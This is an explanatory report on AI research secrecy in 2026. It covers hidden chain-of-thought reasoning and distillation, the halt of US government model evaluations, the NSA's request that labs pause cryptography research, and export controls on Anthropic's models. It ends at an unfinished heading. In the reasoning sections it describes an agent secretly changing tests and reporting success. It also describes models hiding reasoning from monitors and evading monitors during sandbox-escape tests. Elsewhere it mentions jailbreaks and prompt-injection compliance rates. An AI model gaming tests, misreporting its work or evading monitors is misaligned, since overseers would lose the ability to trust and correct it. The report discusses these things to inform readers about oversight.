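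The labs hide their models' reasoning from American customers and competitors as well as Chinese ones, which fits a commercial motive. But a lab that keeps finding tens of thousands of false accounts has good reason to doubt it can tell which customers are American. According to 许, Anthropic also turned away distillers who were paying for trillions of tokens, and called the lost revenue meaningful. That was a real sacrifice, though a company protecting its long-term lead over competitors might make it too. Competition explains why the labs began hiding the reasoning, and Chinese copying has since given them a stronger reason to continue.

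### Has hiding the text slowed the copying?

Summaries didn't stop the campaigns of late 2025 and 2026, which all came after the three labs had adopted the practice. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another attempt to extract protected reasoning, starting in early July 2026. OpenAI linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). In October, Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) reported a flaw at OpenAI that had exposed reasoning traces.

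Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July and claimed that it matched Claude Fable 5, one of the models it was accused of copying. The summaries may still have hindered Moonshot, because K3 might have been better, or ready sooner, if the company could have read Claude's reasoning freely.

Stronger defences arrived in the second half of 2026, and early results are impressive. Anthropic estimated in October that it had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

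OpenAI's figure comes from its own testers, and a determined distiller may think of something they didn't. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and it warned that distillers could move to less protected models. Both companies measured how much text got out, not how much it improved anyone's models. Chinese developers can also keep training on what they have already collected. The next generation of Chinese models will provide better evidence, although new chips or better research could hide the effect of losing access to American models' reasoning.

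### Who can still read the reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to notice deception. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent secretly changes the tests instead. The agent then reports that every test passes, but its chain of thought may contain the plan to change them. A summary of the chain of thought can omit that plan because summaries are short, and some of OpenAI's early summaries were also wrong.

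O'Shei objects that customers pay for this text and need it when they give agents complicated work. The chain of thought isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and without it a faulty agent may run longer before anyone intervenes. Labs can still read the text, as OpenAI does when it monitors its own coding agents, but customers have to trust that the labs are looking for the right problems and will report what they find.

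Independent alignment researchers lose more. One of their basic questions is whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer or is only a plausible story. They can test this by changing part of a conversation and checking whether the model still reaches the same conclusion from the same reasoning. To prevent copying, OpenAI's new defences discard the protected reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message, which also rules out some versions of this experiment. Researchers can still run it on open models such as R1, whose developer, DeepSeek, shows outsiders more reasoning than the companies that accuse it of copying American models' reasoning. But the results may not hold for the strongest American models.

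The US agencies' advice could also leave some researchers testing a degraded model without knowing it. The agencies recommend that labs secretly give worse answers to suspected distillers, for example with shallower reasoning, but tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any such change. SecureWorld notes that it is hard to tell a distiller from a legitimate heavy user. A researcher who sends thousands of similar questions about how a model reasons looks a lot like a distiller, so a lab could degrade that researcher's answers by mistake.

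Labs invite a few evaluators to read the reasoning they hide from other users. In early 2026, METR read raw chains of thought from four companies' internal models, in a pilot that any of the companies could have left without announcing it. A university researcher with an ordinary account doesn't get this access.

The reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. It presented this as reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily use it to mislead a monitor. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that models were getting better at controlling their reasoning when asked, and that they increasingly solved hard problems without visible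 reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. If so, the written reasoning will probably become less informative as labs build stronger models. Distillers would also learn less from it, which would weaken the case for hiding it.

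The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. When it told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. A customer who sees an agent's actions and only a summary of its reasoning is not much better placed to catch such behavior than that monitor.

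## When has a government stopped AI results from being published?

In June 2026 the US government reportedly told its own AI testing centre to stop publishing results. That autumn the National Security Agency, which eavesdrops and breaks codes for the United States, reportedly asked private frontier labs to pause research into the weaknesses of encryption. The labs might have published that research, and officials reportedly feared that China would steal it.

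### What the testing centre used to publish

The Biden administration founded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's best-known later reports compared Chinese models with American ones.

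CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek gives an idea of what readers could learn. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about twelve times as likely to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. A company could use these figures to choose a model for customer service without running its own tests.

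CAISI published another DeepSeek evaluation on 1 May 2026. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that the administration had directed the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The newspaper attributed this to several unnamed people. Five months later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

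### A classified process

A week before the Journal's report, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. A letter from Republican senator Ted Budd (Budd, 2026) describes the parts that relate to publication. The order tells the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced models. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when it is appropriate to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers.

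CAISI routinely published its assessments, but under the order an assessment starts out secret, and one intelligence official decides who else may see it. The classified process covers only hacking, though, and CAISI also tested models for other things, so the order doesn't explain why the centre would stop publishing altogether.

The government has a good argument for keeping some of these tests secret. A serious test of hacking ability may contain working attacks on real software, and its results show which defences fail. NSA testers can also compare a model's attacks with what they know about foreign hackers and American networks, a comparison they could hardly publish. Even a score alone can help a foreign state, because it shows which American model is most worth stealing or misusing.

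The argument is much weaker for CAISI's reports on Chinese models. China's government can run the same tests on DeepSeek's public weights, and DeepSeek presumably knows its own models better than CAISI does. A published evaluation might help the company fix a weakness or learn how far behind American officials think it is. These are small gains compared with the benefit to American businesses that might otherwise install an unsafe model.

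Budd sent his objection to two White House officials on 26 June. He accepted that adversaries might steal American technology or corrupt the data that models learn from, and he praised the NSA's expertise. But he thought CAISI's published findings helped other researchers and steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. He asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible". Budd wanted publication because of competition with China, which is also one of the usual reasons for secrecy.

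The public lost a comparison that no lab had paid for or written. Outside researchers lost the chance to criticise the government's methods, and other testers couldn't check their own results against the government's.

Labs also can no longer see how their competitors did on the same government tests, or cite a good result to customers. A lab may still hear privately about its own models, but for the classified assessments that depends on the NSA director. If a finding stays classified, the lab may also have to keep it from most of the engineers who could fix the problem, because they lack security clearances. OpenAI evidently valued the centre, because by August the company had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News.

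### Secret rules for voluntary tests

The June order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models before release. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in early November, the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

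Fear of espionage is a poor reason to keep most of such a framework secret. A foreign state would learn very little about building or attacking a model from the names of the testing agencies, the number of days they get, or a company's right to appeal. The exact pass marks might be an exception, because they would show which abilities worry American officials most. The government could remove those marks before publishing the rest.

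Without seeing the rules, the public can't tell whether a lab has followed them or judge how voluntary they are. The second question is fair because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

By November the testing centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in. ABC News put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent.

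Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worried that officials might alter or mute findings to please the tech industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

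These troubles make the motive for the halt less clear. The reported reason is national security, but a tiny centre that keeps losing its directors would probably publish less anyway, and an administration that wants good relations with AI companies has other reasons not to publish embarrassing test results. If security were the only concern, the government could have kept publishing the reports on Chinese models and withheld the rest.

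### The encryption findings

In the second case, a security agency went directly to the labs and reportedly asked them to stop a line of research into the mathematics that keeps messages, bank transfers and passwords private. This wasn't alignment research, which tries to make AI systems follow their developers' intentions. But it was partly related to safety, because the labs describe the experiments partly as tests of what a model can do before they release it.

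Most encrypted connections on the internet begin with either RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Both depend on mathematical problems that are easy to create but, as far as anyone has publicly shown, impractical for an ordinary computer to solve. A large quantum computer could solve them, so governments and companies have begun moving to "post-quantum" methods based on other problems.

Anthropic was still publishing attacks on cryptography on 28 July 2026, when it released *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The paper describes two attacks that its researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing documents. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

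The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, welcomed the timing because the world was choosing new encryption methods anyway, and he thought it was better to find their flaws before everyone had installed them. In his best case, the new methods would survive the attacks and deserve more trust.

Anthropic published again on 30 November, this time on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum methods. Its papers included a theoretical quantum attack. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, judged that using it against today's systems would take quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions".

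Two days later, the NSA said in an advisory that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight technology companies backed the call, and on the same day US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

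On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the story in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly and consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". They had also restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

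Withholding the dates is unusual, but it makes sense if a foreign intelligence service might be reading. Someone who knew when each lab made its discovery could match the date to the models the lab had then and estimate how capable a model must be to repeat the work.

The partial disclosure caused problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or explained whether the findings broke them or only weakened the assumptions behind them. Without those details, people online spread rumours that banks would be defenceless within days. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and a US official told people they didn't have to hoard food.

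The warnings also revealed to foreign mathematicians that there is a flaw and roughly where to look for it. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed but couldn't give all the details, and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. His advice doesn't confirm which method is weak.

### Did the labs stop?

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The joint statement two days later did not mention a request or a pause.

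*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on 6 December, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the administration since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it was "unclear if all did". These details come from the copy of the article that interstice (2026) posted to LessWrong.

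Reuters gave a more definite account, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed people told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic had been on hold since October, and both said Google's work had almost stopped in November. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, notes that nobody had reported Google's pause before.

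The companies' statement is compatible with a pause, because they explained why they test their models on cryptography but didn't say whether they were still doing so that week. Anthropic's lattice papers are harder to reconcile with a pause, because they came out while its work was supposedly on hold. Anthropic may have finished the research before October, or the pause may have covered only the encryption in use today. All three labs most likely stopped at least some of this work, but the evidence comes from a handful of anonymous sources, and none of the accounts defines exactly what the labs agreed to stop.

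Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering broader restrictions. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant code-breaking result first. Companies might also have to limit how customers use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA had shown the companies its proposals, but Reuters couldn't establish whether they would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

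### Would a pause protect anyone?

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. This is the clearest case so far in which espionage, rather than publication or commercial rivalry, is the stated reason for holding AI research back. It also explains why the NSA would ask the labs to pause the work instead of only asking them not to publish it. A mathematical attack is as hard to guard as an algorithmic insight, and if a lab can't protect an idea, the only safe course is to delay the research that would produce it.

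Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because many able researchers have openly tried to break it and failed. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

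The joint statement cites Goldwasser's argument and adds that "American labs are not the only research labs". The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same point to Reuters, saying, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry figures and independent experts also insist that controls on research would hurt national security. OpenAI's Sam Altman was friendlier to the NSA, saying on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and "who sees what when".

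Much depends on how soon Chinese labs could make the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause had used up about two-thirds of the lead.

But the 90-day figure is for models in general. If breaking encryption takes the enormous computing power that VandeHei's account suggests, Chinese labs with fewer advanced chips could be much further behind on this problem than on ordinary tasks. They would then gain more from stealing a finished method, particularly one that reduced the computing power needed. The NSA's fear of theft makes most sense if China has mathematicians who could use such an attack but lacks the computers to find it.

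A delay is also more useful if defenders spend it adopting the post-quantum standards, which already exist but will take years to install everywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, which they describe as several years earlier than they had intended. Every month without a practical attack protects anyone who hasn't switched yet. It does less for messages that adversaries have already stored, because those keep their old encryption, though some will matter less by the time anyone can read them.

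The NSA's own interests complicate this, because an agency that breaks codes could gain from being the only one to know about a weakness, and a right to see results first would give it that knowledge. In December it seemed to act against that interest by telling American institutions to replace the vulnerable systems, since foreign governments could read the advice too. But outsiders can't tell how much it kept back for its own use.

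A pause also stops people who want to fix flaws from looking for them. One of Reuters' sources complained that leading American labs were at a virtual standstill just when everyone was worried about old encryption. The other said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. If a lab's safety team is not allowed to test how well a new model breaks codes, the lab may release the model without knowing.

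A sensible compromise would let the labs keep testing in small, well-guarded teams, with a deadline for telling the makers of affected systems. The NSA reportedly wanted something similar after the pause, though no public account mentions a deadline.

### The NSA's earlier attempt

The NSA had tried to restrain cryptography research before. Until the 1970s governments did most of this work in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret key. Three researchers at MIT developed RSA the following year. The NSA's main fear at the time was that foreign governments would learn to make codes it couldn't break, which was almost the reverse of its worry in 2026.

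The first attempts to restrain academic cryptographers went badly. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, warning that presenting cryptography papers to an international audience could violate arms-export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. That October, on the advice of Stanford's lawyer, Hellman presented his students' papers himself so that they would not bear the legal risk. In 1978 the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep secret a cipher device he had tried to patent, then withdrew the order after protests.

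Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, turned to negotiation. At his request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university officials and the NSA's general counsel. They considered review required by law, but in February 1981 they recommended a trial of voluntary review.

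Under the scheme, the NSA would tell researchers which subjects concerned it, and authors could send it their manuscripts before publication. The agency would reply promptly, mark anything it wanted them to change, delay or leave out, and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five people with security clearances. The NSA's director would choose two, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only give advice, and authors who still disagreed could publish anyway.

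Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought restraints would damage research and weaken protection for the public's private data, and that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

The total number of papers that went through the scheme is uncertain, but it was probably in the dozens in the first few years. The NSA objected to very few of them. Some authors sent copies to the agency and their colleagues at the same time, so the agency had no chance to object first.

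The scheme faded because it was voluntary and because the research spread. Cryptographers founded an international association in 1982 and held yearly conferences in America and Europe, so an American author who held back a result could easily lose credit for it to someone abroad. Papers also became easier to copy. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, describing two ciphers, for review, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which had large government contracts, complied. One of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the next year.

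| | Voluntary scheme of 1981 | Request and proposals of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Any cryptographer willing to send in a paper | Three companies so far; perhaps the whole AI industry |
| What the NSA asks for | A look at manuscripts before publication | A pause in research, then clearances and a first look at findings |
| Who hears an appeal | A committee of five, mostly chosen from outside the NSA | Nobody, as far as public reports show |
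| What the public knew | The terms, from the start | Nothing for months, then leaks |

The 2026 request is stronger than the older scheme, which did not restrict the research itself and let authors ignore the reply. Reuters calls the proposed clearances the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of encryption programs.

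The NSA may also get more cooperation this time. In 1981 it had to persuade scattered academics who built their careers on publishing and gained little by agreeing, but in 2026 it needed only three companies, all of which want the government's goodwill. Xerox's behaviour in 1989 suggests how such companies respond. But the agency still has no influence over labs in Beijing or Hangzhou, and foreign research did as much as anything to make the first scheme irrelevant.

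## Do export controls and secrecy laws restrict what safety researchers may share?

The NSA asked the labs to pause their work, but the US Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sharing certain technology with foreigners, including its own foreign employees. These export controls rarely stop anyone from publishing a safety paper, but they can stop a researcher from showing a foreign colleague the unpublished work behind it. In June 2026 the department used them to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models.

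### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to goods, software and technology. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something. It can be a design file or a conversation. Whether someone needs a licence to share it depends on what the information is for, where it is going and who will use it.

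Most alignment research doesn't match anything on the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. Weapons-related tests and detailed knowledge of advanced chips are more likely to. A Biden administration rule would have added the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025 (*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Harvard Law Review).

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, an American engineer who explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague in San Francisco has exported it to China under this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* adds that the rule does not apply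 to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States, so it may apply to one Chinese-born researcher in a lab but not to another.

Export regulations do not restrict most open science. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified information once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Placing a copy in a library or presenting the information at an open conference is enough. *Publicly Available*, guidance from SLAC, a national physics laboratory in California, also lists posting online and submitting a manuscript.

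Results that researchers intend to publish can be exempt from export controls even before publication, if they come from fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. In separate guidance, the bureau explains that a collaboration limited to fundamental research needs no licence even if it involves Chinese institutions on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans may need a licence to supply.

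### How secrecy removes the exemption

Research at a company can count as fundamental research, just as university research can, because the definition depends on openness, not on who employs the researchers. But once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the regulations apply to it if it is otherwise the kind of information they cover. A lab that withholds a paper for fear of Chinese spies may therefore have to check which employees are allowed to read it.

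Researchers can also lose the export-control exemption through internal review. They keep it if a review only protects patent rights and causes only a temporary delay, or if a sponsor only checks for secrets it supplied itself. Checking whether a paper would help competitors goes beyond those purposes. An embargo like the one DeepMind reportedly imposed could suspend the exemption until the researchers were free to publish.

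A project can also lose the exemption by limiting who may join. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, tells its scientists that accepting citizenship restrictions on the research team has this effect. A lab that keeps Chinese employees off an alignment project as a precaution could make it legally harder to include colleagues from other countries.

The exemption also applies only to the results of the research. If a team starts with a controlled model or chip design, its plan to publish a paper doesn't entitle a foreign member to see that model or design. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an older edition of the rules, gave the example of someone who wants to send a copy of their doctoral research abroad. They could send it freely if it qualified as fundamental research, but otherwise they would need a licence or an exception.

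### A team with one foreign member

Suppose an alignment team at an American lab wants to test whether an unreleased model hides its goals. One member is a Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa, and the Commerce Department has told the lab that foreigners need a licence to use the model. Whether she may see a piece of material depends on what type it is.

| Material | Does she need a licence? | Why |
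|---|---|---|
| Published papers on the team's method | No | Published information is exempt |
| The team's own paper, once the lab has agreed to publish it | No | It is fundamental research intended for publication |
| The model's weights | Almost certainly | Whoever has them has the technology itself |
| The model's answers to her questions | Yes, under the department's order | The department treats access as an export, though lawyers dispute this |
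| Notes on weaknesses that the lab will keep secret | Perhaps | The notes are proprietary, so it depends on what they contain |
| Results of a bioweapons test | Perhaps, even without an order on the model | The answers may contain controlled information |

A researcher barred from working with a controlled model could still invent a method, write the code and try it on a model whose weights are public. Her colleagues would then have to run it on the controlled model without her, and might have to withhold some of the results from her. This is a poor way to do alignment research, because the person who understands a method best is often the one who notices when a result looks wrong.

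The lab could apply for a licence. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work while officials review the application. Some exceptions let nationals of partner countries see certain technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Test results that count as military technical data come under stricter rules, under which officials have a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals.

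Just Security recommends that labs adopt technology control plans, which the defence and chip industries use to set out who may see what and under which conditions. A lab would record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Most employees would need only basic checks, and the strictest would apply to people who can move weights or disable safeguards. Matching the checks to the risk is reasonable, but it puts a heavy burden on safety work, because alignment researchers often need the weights to study what happens inside a model, and testers may need to switch off its safeguards to find out what it can do.

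### The order of 12 June

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. Amazon, which has a large stake in Anthropic, then warned the government about a jailbreak that got past some of those safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that officials told Anthropic on 12 June to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

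The department's letter required a licence before any foreign person, in any country, could have access to either model, including foreigners working in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department often sends companies private letters like this about exports of chips to China, but in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, a former State Department legal adviser called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

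The government gave several reasons for the export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in the letter that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). A person familiar with the decision said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). One official instead stressed the jailbreak, and said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences (Axios, 2026, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Another blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export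 controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the jailbreak it had reviewed exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

Fear of foreign spies explains why the government restricted foreigners, but not why it applied the same restrictions to a British safety tester as to a Russian intelligence officer. The jailbreak is an even weaker explanation, because an American criminal could have used it too, and the order didn't apply to Americans. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* suggested that officials were using export controls as a convenient way to target Anthropic, with which the administration was already quarrelling. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan,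 2026) lends this some support, reporting that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, described the controls in October as a way to rein in AI companies.

### Is using a model an export?

The order was based on the assumption that a foreigner who sends a question to a model and reads its answer has received an export. But Mayer Brown cites earlier opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export as long as nobody transferred the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department didn't yet have that power.

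A Harvard Law Review essay expected the department to argue that giving someone access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because users can distil a model from its answers. The essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software, which programmers write as source code and a computer runs in a translated form called object code. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answer an export when the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make object code one.

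A better argument for the government is that an answer might itself contain controlled information, such as code for a missile guidance system (an example from an earlier Just Security article). But that would justify controls only on particular answers, and the order covered all use of the models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and found its legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

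The dispute matters to safety testers abroad, who mostly prompt a model without seeing its weights. If using a model is not an export, they usually need no licence. Foreign employees who access the weights would probably still need one if the department controls the model, because even critics of the order accept that weights are technology.

### Who lost access

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the ban effectively stopped any company it applied to from continuing its AI research and development, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. She thought this made the ban untenable in the long run.

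Toner slightly overstates the immediate effect, since the order covered two models and Anthropic could keep working with its others. But a lab needs its newest models to build and test the next ones. Her centre estimated that in 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who would need a licence is smaller, because that figure includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad.

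Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, also lost access. The order was meant to keep the models from foreign intelligence, but parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 too, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. A US official reportedly said that these included its red teams, the staff who attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses.

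Companies that had been using Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems had to stop too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes a letter in which more than a hundred technology and security executives complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders".

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. For a few days, Anthropic's foreign researchers could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s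 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

An interruption of less than three weeks probably did more to delay research than to destroy it. The lasting problem is that a lab can't plan around an order that may arrive by private letter on a Friday afternoon. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Toner proposed that a technically capable government agency regularly assess the strongest models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. This would give officials time to find a weakness and discuss it with the lab before the lab was under pressure to release the model.

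### Could the government make AI research secret?

To stop researchers from publishing, the government would need something stronger than export controls and would have to overcome the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s it tried to control encryption software by treating it as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, and he wanted to publish the source code and discuss it at conferences. The State Department demanded that he get a licence first, and he sued.

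A federal district court ruled in Bernstein's favour in 1996, treating his source code as protected speech. The appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, because object code instructs a machine and explains nothing to a human reader. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, warn against relying too much on *Bernstein*. The case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it, so it is not a binding precedent, and it concerned software used directly in academic research. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, a researcher could publish the code for a new alignment method but might have no right to release the model she tested it on.

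Mark and Scher also ask whether the government could classify AI research as it classifies nuclear weapons design. Under the Atomic Energy Act, sensitive nuclear information can be secret even if a private researcher worked it out without government help. Congress would probably have to pass a similar law for AI. Courts would treat a ban on publication as a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and they presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

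Little safety research would meet that test. A Chinese lab might use an American paper to build a better model a year later, but that harm would be neither direct nor immediate. Instructions for disabling a widely used model's safeguards come closer, but the developer may be able to repair the safeguards. Mark and Scher have no motive to exaggerate these obstacles, because they consider classification a sound policy for restricting dangerous AI. Scher works at MIRI, which has kept most of its results private since 2018.

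These protections help researchers whom the government stops from publishing, but not employees whose lab refuses permission, because the First Amendment limits the government and not private companies. Most of the safety research that labs are known to withhold is unpublished because the lab refused permission.

The Economist warns that allies who lose access to American models may decide to build their own, though the cost of chips makes this difficult. It points to 1946, when Congress ended nuclear cooperation with every foreign country, including Britain, which had shared its early weapons research with America during the war. Britain built its own bomb, and full cooperation resumed only afterwards.

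### Review before publication

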